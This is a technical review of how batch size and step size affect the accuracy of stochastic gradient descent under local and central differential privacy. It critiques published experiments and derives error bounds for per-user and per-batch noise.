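*Stochastic Gradient Descent with Differential Private Updates* (Wessels, 2018), a bachelor thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, repeated the experiments with the same noise, the same two schedules and batch sizes b of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50. It reproduced the main result. At b = 1 the private objective was volatile and far too high, and from b = 5 upwards it was almost the same as without privacy.

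The rerun did not clearly show the worsening at large b. Between b = 5 and b = 50, the final objective hardly changed under either schedule. A small rise may have been hard to see next to the very high values at b = 1, but the thesis gives no evidence of a sharp optimum.

Wessels also doubted that KDDCup99 is a hard enough test. A 2009 analysis by Tavallaee and colleagues had found many duplicate records in it, and 21 trained classifiers all gave the right label for 98% of the training records. Almost any method does well on such data, so a match between private and non-private training shows little. Wessels therefore added NSL-KDD, a version of KDDCup99 without the duplicates and with a larger share of difficult records. Private training again came close to non-private training at b = 5.

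The results for another data set are harder to trust. It consists of 3,279 images from web pages, to be classified as advertisements or other images, and Wessels reduced its 1,560 features to 100. According to the thesis's results section, non-private training did worse than private training at b = 1, but according to the conclusion it did better. Wessels also reports a small gap between the two at b = 5. That would be surprising, because in 100 dimensions the noise at b = 5 still has a typical length of 40, and one pass gives only about 650 updates.

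Wessels also reran the MNIST and KDDCup99 tests with the cross-entropy loss to see whether the result depends on the logistic loss. But with two labels, both losses equal log(1 + e^(−y w·x)), so the extra runs only repeat the original ones with new random noise.

### Batch size and test accuracy

Wu, Li and colleagues (2017, first circulated in 2016) measured accuracy on test data in *Bolt-on Differential Privacy for Scalable Stochastic Gradient Descent-based Analytics*. They used the central model of differential privacy, in which a database owner holds the raw records, trains without noise and adds one noise vector to the final weights. For MNIST, which they reduced to 50 dimensions, they trained one classifier for each of the ten digits and divided the privacy budget evenly among them, so at a total of ε = 4 each classifier had ε = 0.4.

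The experiment used 20 passes over the data and a constant step size of 1/√n for every batch size b. Test accuracy rose from 45% at b = 1 to 71% at b = 10. A single pass at b = 1 also reached 71%, so in this test batching mainly recovered the accuracy lost by making 20 passes instead of one. With a constant step size, the required noise is proportional to the number of passes divided by b. The average length of the noise vector is about 20 for 20 passes at b = 1, about 2 for 20 passes at b = 10, and about 1 for one pass at b = 1.

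Wu and colleagues then tried batches of 50, 100, 150 and 200 with a regularized objective. Accuracy rose with batch size and almost matched that of training without privacy. They again divided the noise by the batch size, which is correct for a constant step size but not for the step size of 1/(λt) that their theory uses for this objective.

The linear loss −y(w·x) with regularization is a simple counterexample. After one pass with steps of 1/(λt), the final weights are the average of yx over all n people, divided by λ. This holds for every batch size, because averaging within batches and then across them gives the same result. Replacing one person's record can therefore move the weights by up to 2/(λn), whatever b is. The paper's formula gives a limit of 4/(λnb), which is 25 times too small at b = 50. The experiments used the logistic loss and capped the early steps, so the exact factor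 is different there, but the proof does not justify dividing by b there either. Some of the improvement from b = 50 to b = 200 may therefore come from weaker privacy.

Better evidence comes from the same test, in which Wu and colleagues also ran a multi-pass version of the 2013 algorithm with a step size of 1/√t. This algorithm adds noise to every update, so dividing the noise by b is correct. Its accuracy also rose as b increased from 50 to 200, but stayed well below the non-private level. In 2013 a batch of 10 was enough on MNIST, but the noise here was far stronger. If ε = 4 has to cover ten classifiers and ten passes, each update gets only ε = 0.04, and the noise in a batch of 50 has a typical length of about 50.

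*Decentralized Differentially Private Without-Replacement Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Jin, He and Dai, 2018) studied a network without a central server. Ten nodes with 6,000 training examples each took turns updating a shared public model. On its turn, a node averaged the gradients of b of its own examples and added one Gaussian noise vector. The nodes made one pass over their data, and the step sizes came from theory and did not depend on b.

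On MNIST, larger batches improved test accuracy when ε was small but could reduce it when ε was large, because the noise was then already weak and larger batches left fewer updates. For one binary classifier in 50 dimensions, the noise in a batch of 50 has a typical length of about 19 at ε = 0.1 and 1.9 at ε = 1, so averaging can help much more at ε = 0.1. Jin and colleagues found the same pattern for a second algorithm, in which each node learns when to use the shared model and when to use its own. That result is less informative because larger batches also gave the nodes fewer chances to learn this choice.

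The trust model resembles that of the hospitals in the previous section, because each node sees its own raw records. But the privacy guarantee covers a single record rather than a whole node. In the paper's main example, wearable sensors collect health data, and if all the records on a node come from the same patient, the guarantee protects each measurement but not the patient as a whole.

### Tests in which people add their own noise

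Of these comparisons, only the one by Nguyễn and colleagues both uses strictly per-user noise and reports classification errors. They trained logistic regression and support vector machines on census records from the United States and Brazil, and compared using one person per update with using large groups. The group size was the larger of 2d log d/ε² and n/1000. At ε = 1, n/1000 is larger for both countries, which gives groups of about 9,000 people for the United States and about 4,000 for Brazil, with about 1,000 updates for each.

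They report that training with one person per update was "rather inaccurate" and conclude that mini-batches are effective. The conclusion is plausible, even though the two methods differed in mechanism as well as group size. The single-person method used the corner mechanism of Duchi and colleagues, while the groups used a mechanism in which each person reports on one random coordinate. This difference matters little because, with 85 or 95 features, the variance of the corner mechanism is about 1.6 times as high, whereas averaging over a group divides the variance by thousands. The flaw they found in the corner mechanism doesn't affect the comparison either, because it arises only when the number of features is even.

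The step size is a more serious problem. Both methods used steps proportional to 1/√t. For Brazil at ε = 1, the noise in a single report has a typical length of about 257, compared with 3.3 for the average of a group. If the first step size was 1, as it was for the groups, the first report moved the weights by about 257. Training with one person per update needs much smaller steps, and Nguyễn and colleagues do not report trying them. They also tested no group sizes between one person and several thousand, so the results do not show at what size larger groups stop helping.

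Other experiments with per-user noise did not vary the batch size. Song and colleagues used batches of 50 throughout their later tests with two privacy levels. Wang and colleagues updated the weights from batches of people too, but compared noise mechanisms. Two 2025 papers, one by Shi and colleagues and one by Xie and colleagues, used one report per update.

*Efficient Full-Stack Private Federated Deep Learning with Post-Quantum Security* (2025) reports federated learning experiments that vary the share of clients taking part in each round. A larger share could lower accuracy under local privacy, where each client adds noise to its own data or gradients, while it usually raised accuracy under central privacy. The paper attributes the drop to the greater total noise that more clients add. The noise in a sum does grow with more clients, but the noise in an average shrinks.

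Repeated participation could explain the result better. If the number of rounds is fixed, doubling the share of clients per round doubles the number of times each client takes part. If clients split their privacy budget over those rounds, the average of each round becomes noisier even though it includes more clients. This cannot happen in a single pass, where each client takes part only once.

In other federated tests, a "batch" is several records held by one participant. In *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024), clients improve a search-ranking model using 2, 4 or 8 of their own queries per round, at ε = 4.5. Larger batches gave better rankings but also used more data. A client with batches of 8 contributed 1,600 queries in total, compared with 400 for a client with batches of 2.

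*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) reports tests of batch size on images of clothing. Batch size had a strong effect when each worker added noise to its own gradients and the server used an averaging rule designed to resist malicious workers. It had almost no effect when workers added noise but nobody attacked, or when they added no noise. The benefit of a larger batch therefore also depends on how the server combines the gradients.

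### Changing the step size with the batch

The clearest tests of the step size come from central differential privacy. *Three Tools for Practical Differential Privacy* (2018) reports experiments with a small neural network trained to recognize objects in CIFAR-10 images. Every run made 60 passes over the training data and ended at ε = 20, a very weak privacy guarantee.

| Batch size | Step size | Test accuracy |
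|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.01 | 61.6% |
| 512 | 0.04 | 64.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.08 | 66.9% |
| 1,024 | 0.01 | 47.2% |

With a fixed step size, increasing the batch size from 128 to 1,024 lowers accuracy by 14 percentage points. When the step size grows in proportion to the batch size, the same increase raises accuracy by 5 points. Testing larger batches with a fixed step size can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about whether they help.

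*Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* (2020) describes a similar test at ε = 3, with 40 or 60 passes and the step size again proportional to b. The training curves were nearly identical across batch sizes. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) reports that, for a fixed number of passes, language models did best when large batches and large step sizes were used together.

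More recent central experiments hold different things fixed, and their results differ accordingly:

- *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD* (2025) covers batches of 100 to 1,000. Larger ones converged more slowly per pass but gave a smaller ε, so the runs did not offer equal privacy.
- *Technical Report* (2025), a study of how noise changes the direction of gradients, includes logistic regression on MNIST. The training loss over 350 updates was almost the same for batches of 2,048 and 4,096. Its explanation is that noise biases the direction in a way that larger batches cannot correct, but the noise may also have been too weak at both sizes to matter. With a fixed number of updates, the larger batch also processes twice as many examples.
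- *Lap2* (2026) reports that the accuracy of an image model on CIFAR-10 peaked at one batch size and then declined slowly. For a smaller network on MNIST, accuracy fell steadily as b grew, at ε = 2 and with 20 passes. If the step size was also constant, this decline may have the same cause as the 47.2% in the table.

None of these numbers applies directly to local privacy. A central trainer repeatedly draws random batches from the same records, and *Subsampling is not Magic* (Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela, 2024) shows that part of the benefit of large batches comes from reducing the randomness of that draw. A server that uses each person's already noisy report only once has a different trade-off. Larger batches still require adjusting the step size, because they mean fewer updates under either privacy model.

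### The missing comparison

| Study | Who sees true gradients | Batch sizes | Step size adjusted to b? | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate, 2013 | Whoever adds up the batch | 1 to 50 | No, two schedules | ε, one pass |
| Wessels | Whoever adds up the batch | 1 to 50 | No, two schedules | ε |
| Wu and colleagues, constant steps | The database owner | 1 to 50 | No | ε, 20 passes |
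| Jin and colleagues | Each node, for its own records | Several | No | ε, one pass |
| Nguyễn and colleagues | Only the person concerned | 1 and several thousand | No | ε, but not the mechanism |
| *Three Tools for Practical Differential Privacy* | The central trainer | 128 to 1,024 | Yes, in proportion to b | ε, 60 passes |

Across the experiments, very small batches worked badly when the noise was strong and the steps were large, but this does not show that they work badly with suitable step sizes. In the 2013 study, the runs at b = 1 used step-size schedules of 1/√t and 10/√t but nothing smaller, although the noise in each update was ten times as large as at b = 10. The tests that did adjust the step size used neural networks, a trusted trainer and many passes over the data.

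No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to combine the conditions that local privacy requires. Such an experiment would train a linear classifier in one pass, with the same randomizer on every person's device and the same n and ε for every batch size b. It would tune the step size separately for each b, ideally on public data so that tuning uses none of the privacy budget, and measure classification error on new examples. Batch sizes would need to run from 1 to several thousand to cover both the range of the 2013 study and the group sizes of Nguyễn and colleagues.

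Repeating the 2013 study would be a good start, because half-sphere sampling on each device nearly matches that study's noise level for batches of ten on MNIST. For batches of five on KDDCup99, it gives slightly less noise, with a variance of about 12.5 compared with 14.4 in the original. Under local privacy, private training would therefore probably still match non-private training at these batch sizes. At b = 50, the noise would be much stronger than in 2013, with a variance of about 2.1 on MNIST instead of 0.38, so results for larger batches could look quite different.

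## Why mini-batches help, and when they cannot

A single pass over n people in batches of size b gives n/b updates, so a larger batch makes each update less noisy but leaves fewer updates. If every person adds their own noise, these two effects nearly cancel, and mini-batches cannot do better than one-person updates with a well-chosen step size. If someone instead adds a single noise vector to each batch, the noise falls faster than the number of updates, and a moderate batch size improves the result considerably.

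### Error bounds for a batch of b people

The standard excess-risk bound for convex losses, which also gave an estimate of the effective sample size, shows how large these effects are. For T updates with a constant step size η, it is

R²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2

where R limits the starting distance from the best weights and G² limits the expected squared length of the averaged noisy gradient. The best step size, η = R/(G√T), gives a bound of RG/√T.

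Batching changes both T and G. The number of updates is n/b. The average of b true gradients has length at most 1, so G² is 1 + V/b with per-user noise and 1 + V/b² with per-batch noise. Substituting these values gives

- with per-user noise: R√((b + V)/n)
- with per-batch noise: R√((b + V/b)/n)

Both formulas are original calculations from the standard bound, not published theorems.

Under per-user noise, the bound rises with b, but only slightly while b is far below V. With V = 960, a batch of 100 raises it by 5% and a batch of 960 by 41%. Under per-batch noise, b + V/b is smallest at b = √V, where it equals 2√V. For V = 960, the best batch size is 31, and the bound is then about a quarter of its value at b = 1. The table gives both bounds for 60,000 people, as multiples of R.

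| Batch size | Updates | Per-user noise | Per-batch noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60,000 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| 10 | 6,000 | 0.127 | 0.042 |
| 31 | 1,935 | 0.129 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 1,200 | 0.130 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 600 | 0.133 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 0.181 | 0.129 |

These figures are useful for comparing batch sizes but not for predicting the loss. With R = 5, the bound at b = 1 is 0.63, which is nearly as large as the logistic loss of a classifier with all weights at zero (0.69).

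When radial noise is added once per batch, √V is about 2d/ε, so halving ε doubles the best batch size. If the server adjusts b to match, halving ε raises the bound by a factor of only √2, whereas under per-user noise it doubles the bound. This fits the experiments by Jin and colleagues, where larger batches helped mainly when ε was small. For their binary classifiers, √V was about 950 at ε = 0.1 and 95 at ε = 1.

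When the server never sees true gradients, a better randomizer helps far more than batching. Replacing radial noise with half-sphere sampling reduces the squared length of a report from about 961 to 107, which lowers the bound at b = 1 from 0.127R to 0.042R. Radial noise reaches a similar bound only with batches of ten and noise added once per batch.

The bounds also imply that individual updates do not need to be accurate, because their errors partly cancel over the whole pass. With small enough steps, 60,000 very inaccurate updates can produce the same result as 100 accurate ones. This weakens a common argument for batching, used by Nguyễn and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, who chose their group sizes so that each averaged gradient would be reasonably accurate.

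The groups used by Nguyễn and colleagues do little harm, however. In their mechanism, a report on one random coordinate has a squared length of about 1,050 when d = 15 and ε = 1. Groups of 41 people, the size given by their rule, would raise the bound by 2%, and the groups of 600 needed to keep all 15 errors below 1 would raise it by 25%. For the Brazilian census data, the squared length is about 42,000, so their groups of 4,000 raise the bound by about 5%. With suitable step sizes, updating after each person would give a slightly lower bound.

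### Smooth losses tolerate larger batches

The term b in b + V appears because the bound assumes the true gradient has length 1 at every update. This is pessimistic, since the average gradient shrinks as the weights approach the optimum. For smooth losses, a finer bound accounts for this. A loss is smooth with constant L if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance the weights move. The logistic loss has L = 1/4 when feature vectors have length at most 1. The hinge loss is not smooth, because its gradient jumps at a margin of 1.

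*How To Make the Gradients Small Stochastically* (2018) gives the bound for smooth convex losses. Up to a constant factor, the excess risk after T updates is at most LR²/T + Rs/√T, where s² is the variance of the gradient estimate. With per-user noise, s² is at most (1 + V)/b. Substituting this and T = n/b gives

bLR²/n + R√((1 + V)/n)

The batch size has disappeared from the noise term. It remains only in the first term, which is the error that would be left after n/b updates with exact gradients. The two terms are equal at

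b = √(n(1 + V))/(LR)

For logistic regression with 60,000 people, V = 960 and R = 5, the batch-size term equals the noise term at about 6,000 people per batch, compared with 960 under the general bound. Batches of 6,000 leave only ten updates. The server should stay well below that size, because the two terms together are then twice the noise term alone. At b = 600, the batch-size term adds about 10% to the noise term.

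With per-batch noise, the smooth bound becomes

bLR²/n + R√((1 + V/b)/n)

In the same example, this is smallest at a batch size of about 200, where it is a ninth of its value at b = 1. So the best batch size for a smooth loss can be several times √V. Both substitutions are also original calculations, and the figures depend on R, whose value is not available to the server in advance.

Training needs several updates however large the batches are. *The Minimax Complexity of Distributed Optimization* (2021) identifies a critical batch size beyond which larger batches do not help, because the noise is already negligible. Even a method with exact gradients needs on the order of √(LR²/α) updates to reach an excess risk of α. With L = 1/4, R = 5 and α = 0.1, that is about eight updates, ignoring constants. Plain gradient descent can need more, because only accelerated methods, which reuse the direction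 of earlier steps, achieve this rate.

In *SGD*, Gower, Loizou and colleagues (2019) derived the batch size that minimizes the total number of gradient calculations in non-private training. This size grows with the variance of the gradients at the best weights and is 1 when that variance is zero. Privacy noise is just as strong at the best weights as elsewhere, so the result might seem to suggest that private training needs large batches.

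But that result concerns repeated draws from a fixed data set. There, the sampling error falls faster than 1/b as the batch approaches the size of the data set, because a batch that includes all the data has no sampling error. When b new people each send a private report, the privacy noise in the average always has variance V/b, and the smaller number of updates exactly offsets this reduction.

### A batch step is b small steps

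The cancellation has a simple explanation. If r₁, …, r_b are the reports in a batch, all calculated at the weights w, then

w − η · (1/b) Σ rᵢ = w − (η/b)r₁ − (η/b)r₂ − … − (η/b)r_b

One batch update with step size η is therefore the same as b one-person updates with step size η/b, except that everyone computes their report from the weights at the start of the batch. With one-person updates, each person after the first would use weights that earlier reports had already changed slightly.

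This difference is small in Ana and Ben's example. Their joint update with a step size of 0.5 gives the weights (0.420, −0.270), while two separate updates with a step size of 0.25 give (0.419, −0.273).

Under per-user noise, averaging a batch of b gradients works like reducing the step size from η to η/b, and a server can usually get the same effect by reducing the step size without batching. Each of the b noise vectors enters the weights with the factor η/b, so together they add a variance of b(η/b)²V = η²V/b, whether the server adds them at once or one at a time.

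Large steps make the batch slightly worse than its one-person equivalent. Take a single weight with curvature κ, and let training with a constant step size settle into a balance. With batches, the noise leaves a variance of

ηV/(bκ(2 − ηκ))

For one-person updates with step size η/b, ηκ/b replaces ηκ inside the brackets. When b is large, the variance with batches is 5% higher than with one-person updates at ηκ = 0.1 and twice as high at ηκ = 1. One-person updates have lower variance because each report can correct some of the errors introduced just before it.

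An exact analysis of one-pass training shows the same dependence on the step size. Lin, Kolaczyk and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares*, studied the squared loss with one person per update and Gaussian noise, when the number of features is comparable to the number of people. They split the expected risk into three parts:

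- the risk of training with exact gradients and infinitesimal steps
- the fluctuations from using one person's data at a time
- the effect of the privacy noise

At each moment, the privacy part of the risk grows in proportion to the noise variance times the square of the step size, and later training gradually removes it. Dividing the step size by b and making b times as many updates therefore divides this part by b, just as averaging b reports does. Their formula gives the risk in this setting, not just an upper bound on it.

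By the same reasoning, a batch with one noise vector reduces noise in two ways. Ten one-person updates with step size η add noise of variance 10η²V to the weights. Reducing the step size to η/10 lowers the variance to η²V/10, as does using a batch of ten with per-user noise and step size η. Replacing the batch's ten noise vectors with one lowers it further, to η²V/100. Any server can use the smaller step, but it also divides by ten the distance that the true gradients can move the weights. Replacing the ten noise vectors with one does not shorten that distance, but it requires a trusted party or a cryptographic protocol to add up the gradients.

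### What the 1/√t schedule does

The 2013 experiments used the same step-size schedule for every batch size, so their results combine both improvements with the effect of making fewer updates. The calculation below, made for this report, shows these effects for 60,000 people, 15 weights and ε = 1, as in the MNIST test, when update t has step size 1/√t.

Over T updates, the step sizes add up to about 2√T. No gradient of the loss is longer than 1, so the true gradients can move the weights at most this far. The squares of the step sizes add up to about log T + 0.58. Multiplying this by the noise variance of one update and taking the square root gives the typical length of the accumulated noise, before any gradient has corrected it.

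| Batch size | Updates | Largest possible movement | Accumulated noise, per batch | Accumulated noise, per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60,000 | 490 | 105 | 105 |
| 10 | 6,000 | 155 | 9.4 | 30 |
| 50 | 1,200 | 69 | 1.7 | 12 |

With per-batch noise, increasing b from 1 to 10 reduces the accumulated noise by a factor of 11 but the possible movement by a factor of only three. At b = 50, there is little noise left to remove, but the possible movement is less than half what it was at b = 10.

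True gradients are usually much shorter than 1, especially in directions where the loss is nearly flat, so a total movement of 69 may be too little. Suppose the 15 features are uncorrelated and equally variable, with feature vectors of length 1. Near zero weights, the logistic loss then has a curvature of 1/60 in every direction. If the curvature stayed at that value, the gradients would multiply the starting distance to the best weights by about e^(−2√T/60) after T updates. Of that distance, 32% would remain after 1,200 updates, 8% after 6,000, and almost none after 60,000.

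The same gradients also remove most of the early noise. The next table includes both effects, for the case where the best weights have length 10. Each total error is the typical distance between the last iterate and the best weights.

| Batch size | Remaining starting distance | Total error, per-batch noise | Total error, per-user noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 7.3 |
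| 50 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 6.5 |

With per-batch noise, the error falls steeply up to b = 10 and then rises, the pattern Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate observed. At b = 50, nearly all of the error comes from ending training too early. With the 10/√t schedule from their second set of runs, the starting distance would vanish even at b = 50, and the error would be 1.9. This agrees with their finding that results worsened less at large b with longer steps.

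In this example, the error rises between b = 10 and b = 50 only if the norm of the best weight vector exceeds about 7. This dependence on the best weights may be one reason why Wessels's rerun, which included other data sets, did not clearly show the decline in accuracy. The example also favors large batches, because the logistic loss becomes flatter as the weights grow, and training would then need even more movement.

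With per-user noise, raising b from 1 to 10 lowers the error from 11.2 to 7.3, even though the server gains no information. The error falls because the steps at b = 1 were too long. A server that updates after every person gets nearly the same error, about 7.4, with a step size of 0.32/√t instead of 1/√t. In general, a step size of c/√t with batches of b corresponds to about c/√(bt) with one-person updates, because batching divides each person's influence by b but reaches any given person after 1/b as many updates, when the step size is √b times as large.

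Under per-user noise, the batch size b has almost no effect on the accuracy of the averaged iterate with suitable step sizes, because the noise averaged over the whole pass has variance V/n for every b. With per-batch noise, this variance is V/(bn).

This agrees with Duchi and colleagues' theorem that updates that each use one person's data already reach the best possible rate, so batches with per-user noise could improve at most the constant. Dufraiche and colleagues remarked in 2026 that batches have little effect on the number of records needed, and they gave the same reason, that each example still enters the training only once.

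### Reasons to use batches anyway

Batches save time by letting people answer simultaneously, with almost no loss of accuracy. With 60,000 people, V = 960 and one second per exchange, batches of 100 shorten training from 17 hours, when people answer one at a time, to ten minutes, while the general bound rises by 5%. Batches of 1,000 would take one minute but raise that bound by 43%. For the logistic loss, the smooth bound suggests that batches would reduce accuracy less than the general bound implies.

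System designers may therefore prefer to fix the number of rounds first. *Learning with User-Level Local Differential Privacy* (2024) does this for people who each hold several examples, with a privacy guarantee that covers all of a person's examples. The method randomly divides people into one group per planned update and uses each group once.

Mini-batches also make ordinary step sizes usable. The best constant step size under per-user noise is Rb/√(n(b + V)). With R = 5, this is 0.0007 at b = 1 but 0.46 at b = 1,000. If the server tries a step size of 0.5, a common first guess, the bound at b = 1 is 240, almost 400 times its best value. At b = 1,000 it is 0.91, compared with a best value of 0.90. A step size that is wrong by a given factor raises the bound by the same factor at every batch size, but with large batches a guess based on non-private training is much more likely to be close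 to the best step size.

This matters more under local privacy than elsewhere, because testing several step sizes uses up people's privacy budgets. A server can also use the formula to choose small steps without tuning, since it knows n, b and V in advance and only R is uncertain. Batching is therefore a convenient but not essential way to avoid a bad step size.

For strongly convex losses, large batches can replace a decreasing step-size schedule. *High-Probability Convergence of SGD via Batched Updates* (2026) uses a constant step size of 1/(2L), which does not depend on the noise, and suppresses the noise with very large batches. About 4(L/κ) log n updates, where κ is the smallest curvature, are enough for a near-optimal guarantee on the last iterate.

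For logistic regression with λ = 0.1, L is at most 0.35 and κ is at least 0.1. With 60,000 people, the rule gives about 154 updates, each using a batch of about 390 people and a step size of 1.4. The guarantee is worse than the best possible rate by logarithmic factors, and log n alone is 11 here. The proof assumes that the noise has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Gaussian noise and half-sphere sampling satisfy this condition, but radial and Laplace noise do not.

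### Why large batches help a central trainer

Researchers who train neural networks with central differential privacy often recommend very large batches. Their reasons mostly do not apply to local privacy, because a central trainer holds the records and can use each one many times.

For each update, the trainer typically includes each record with probability q, so an average batch contains b = qn records. An observer who does not know whether Ana's record was in the batch learns less about her, so smaller batches need less noise. Let σ(q) be the standard deviation of the noise the trainer must add to the sum of the gradients to achieve a given guarantee after T updates. Räisä and colleagues proved that σ(q) approaches q · σ(1) as T grows.

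The trainer divides the sum by b to get an average gradient, and because b is proportional to q, the factor q cancels. With 60,000 records, a batch of 600 needs a hundredth of the noise that the full batch needs, but the trainer also divides by a number a hundred times smaller, so the privacy noise in the average gradient is the same in both cases.

The benefit of a larger batch then comes from lower sampling error, since a random batch does not represent the whole data set exactly. When T is small, larger batches also reduce the privacy noise in the average. For a single update, Räisä and colleagues proved this under a condition they had checked numerically, and Kalinin later proved that the condition holds for practical settings.

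All of these results compare batch sizes at a fixed number of updates, so the improvement from a batch ten times as large requires ten times as many gradient calculations and more computing time. Under local differential privacy, a server that makes only one pass over the data would have to make fewer updates if it used larger batches. If the server can see who answers, choosing people at random also gives no privacy benefit, so each person must add the full amount of noise.

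A local server could copy the central approach by using Gaussian noise and querying each person repeatedly, but it would gain almost nothing. If each person answers m times, the noise variance of each report must rise from V to mV. For a fixed number of updates T, each batch contains mn/T people, so the privacy noise in the average has variance mV · T/(mn) = VT/n, which does not depend on m. Only the sampling error falls as m grows, and even at m = 1 its variance is at most 1/V of the privacy noise variance. With V around 835, as for optimized Gaussian noise at ε = 1, removing the sampling error completely would reduce the total variance by at most about 0.1%.

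Dörmann, Frisk and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Noise Is Accounted Equally*, pointed out that sampling error disturbs central training much as privacy noise does, but the privacy calculation does not count it as protection. They therefore recommended larger batches with more added noise. On CIFAR-10 images, they reached 70.1% accuracy at ε = 7.42 with batches of about 17% of the data, compared with 66.2% at ε = 7.53 in earlier work.

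If the number of passes is fixed instead of the number of updates, central training behaves much more like local training. *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* observed that the standard deviation of the noise in the sum must then grow roughly as √b, and Dörmann and colleagues confirmed this. The noise variance in the average is therefore proportional to b/b², or 1/b, as with per-user noise. A larger batch with a proportionally larger step size should give nearly the same result, which explains why the training curves in that paper were almost identical across batch sizes.

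Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined training with a fixed number of passes over the data in more detail in *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*. They adapted pretrained image and text models to new tasks, and tuned the step size and the clipping limit separately for each batch size. Using all the data as a single batch performed poorly. Older advice, to increase the batch size until the noise in the average gradient stops falling, always leads to that choice when the number of passes is fixed, because the noise keeps falling as the batch grows.

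They proposed using the cumulative noise instead, which is √T times the standard deviation of the noise in one sum. Under strong privacy, it was nearly constant over a wide range of batch sizes, as the √b rule predicts. Within that range, a moderate batch size that left enough updates worked best. On CIFAR-100 images, good accuracy required at least about 20 updates, which limits the batch size to about 20,000 for eight passes over 50,000 images.

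Rehn and colleagues also found that stronger privacy favours smaller batches, which seems to contradict the √V rule for per-batch noise. The results differ because they draw random batches repeatedly. In one pass with per-batch noise, a small batch gets as much noise as a large one, so stronger privacy makes larger batches more valuable. In repeated passes with random draws, small batches need less noise, and under strong privacy this reduction almost fully offsets the larger number of updates. Under weak privacy the reduction is smaller, and small batches accumulate more noise.

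Private training still works best with larger batches than non-private training. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026) tested several optimizers, including Muon, on a language model with 30 million parameters. With step size and momentum tuned for each batch size, the best batch size was between 32 and 64 without privacy and between 1,024 and 4,096 with central privacy. Across the paper's two tasks, the best batch size was 15 to 300 times larger with privacy when the number of passes or amount of text was fixed.

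Part of this shift would be expected even if larger batches did not reduce the total noise. Without privacy, the general bound is proportional to √b, so making fewer updates worsens it even at small batch sizes. With noise that follows the 1/b rule, the bound is proportional to √(b + V), so making fewer updates matters little until b approaches V. Small advantages of larger batches, such as less noise under weak privacy, can then determine which size is best.
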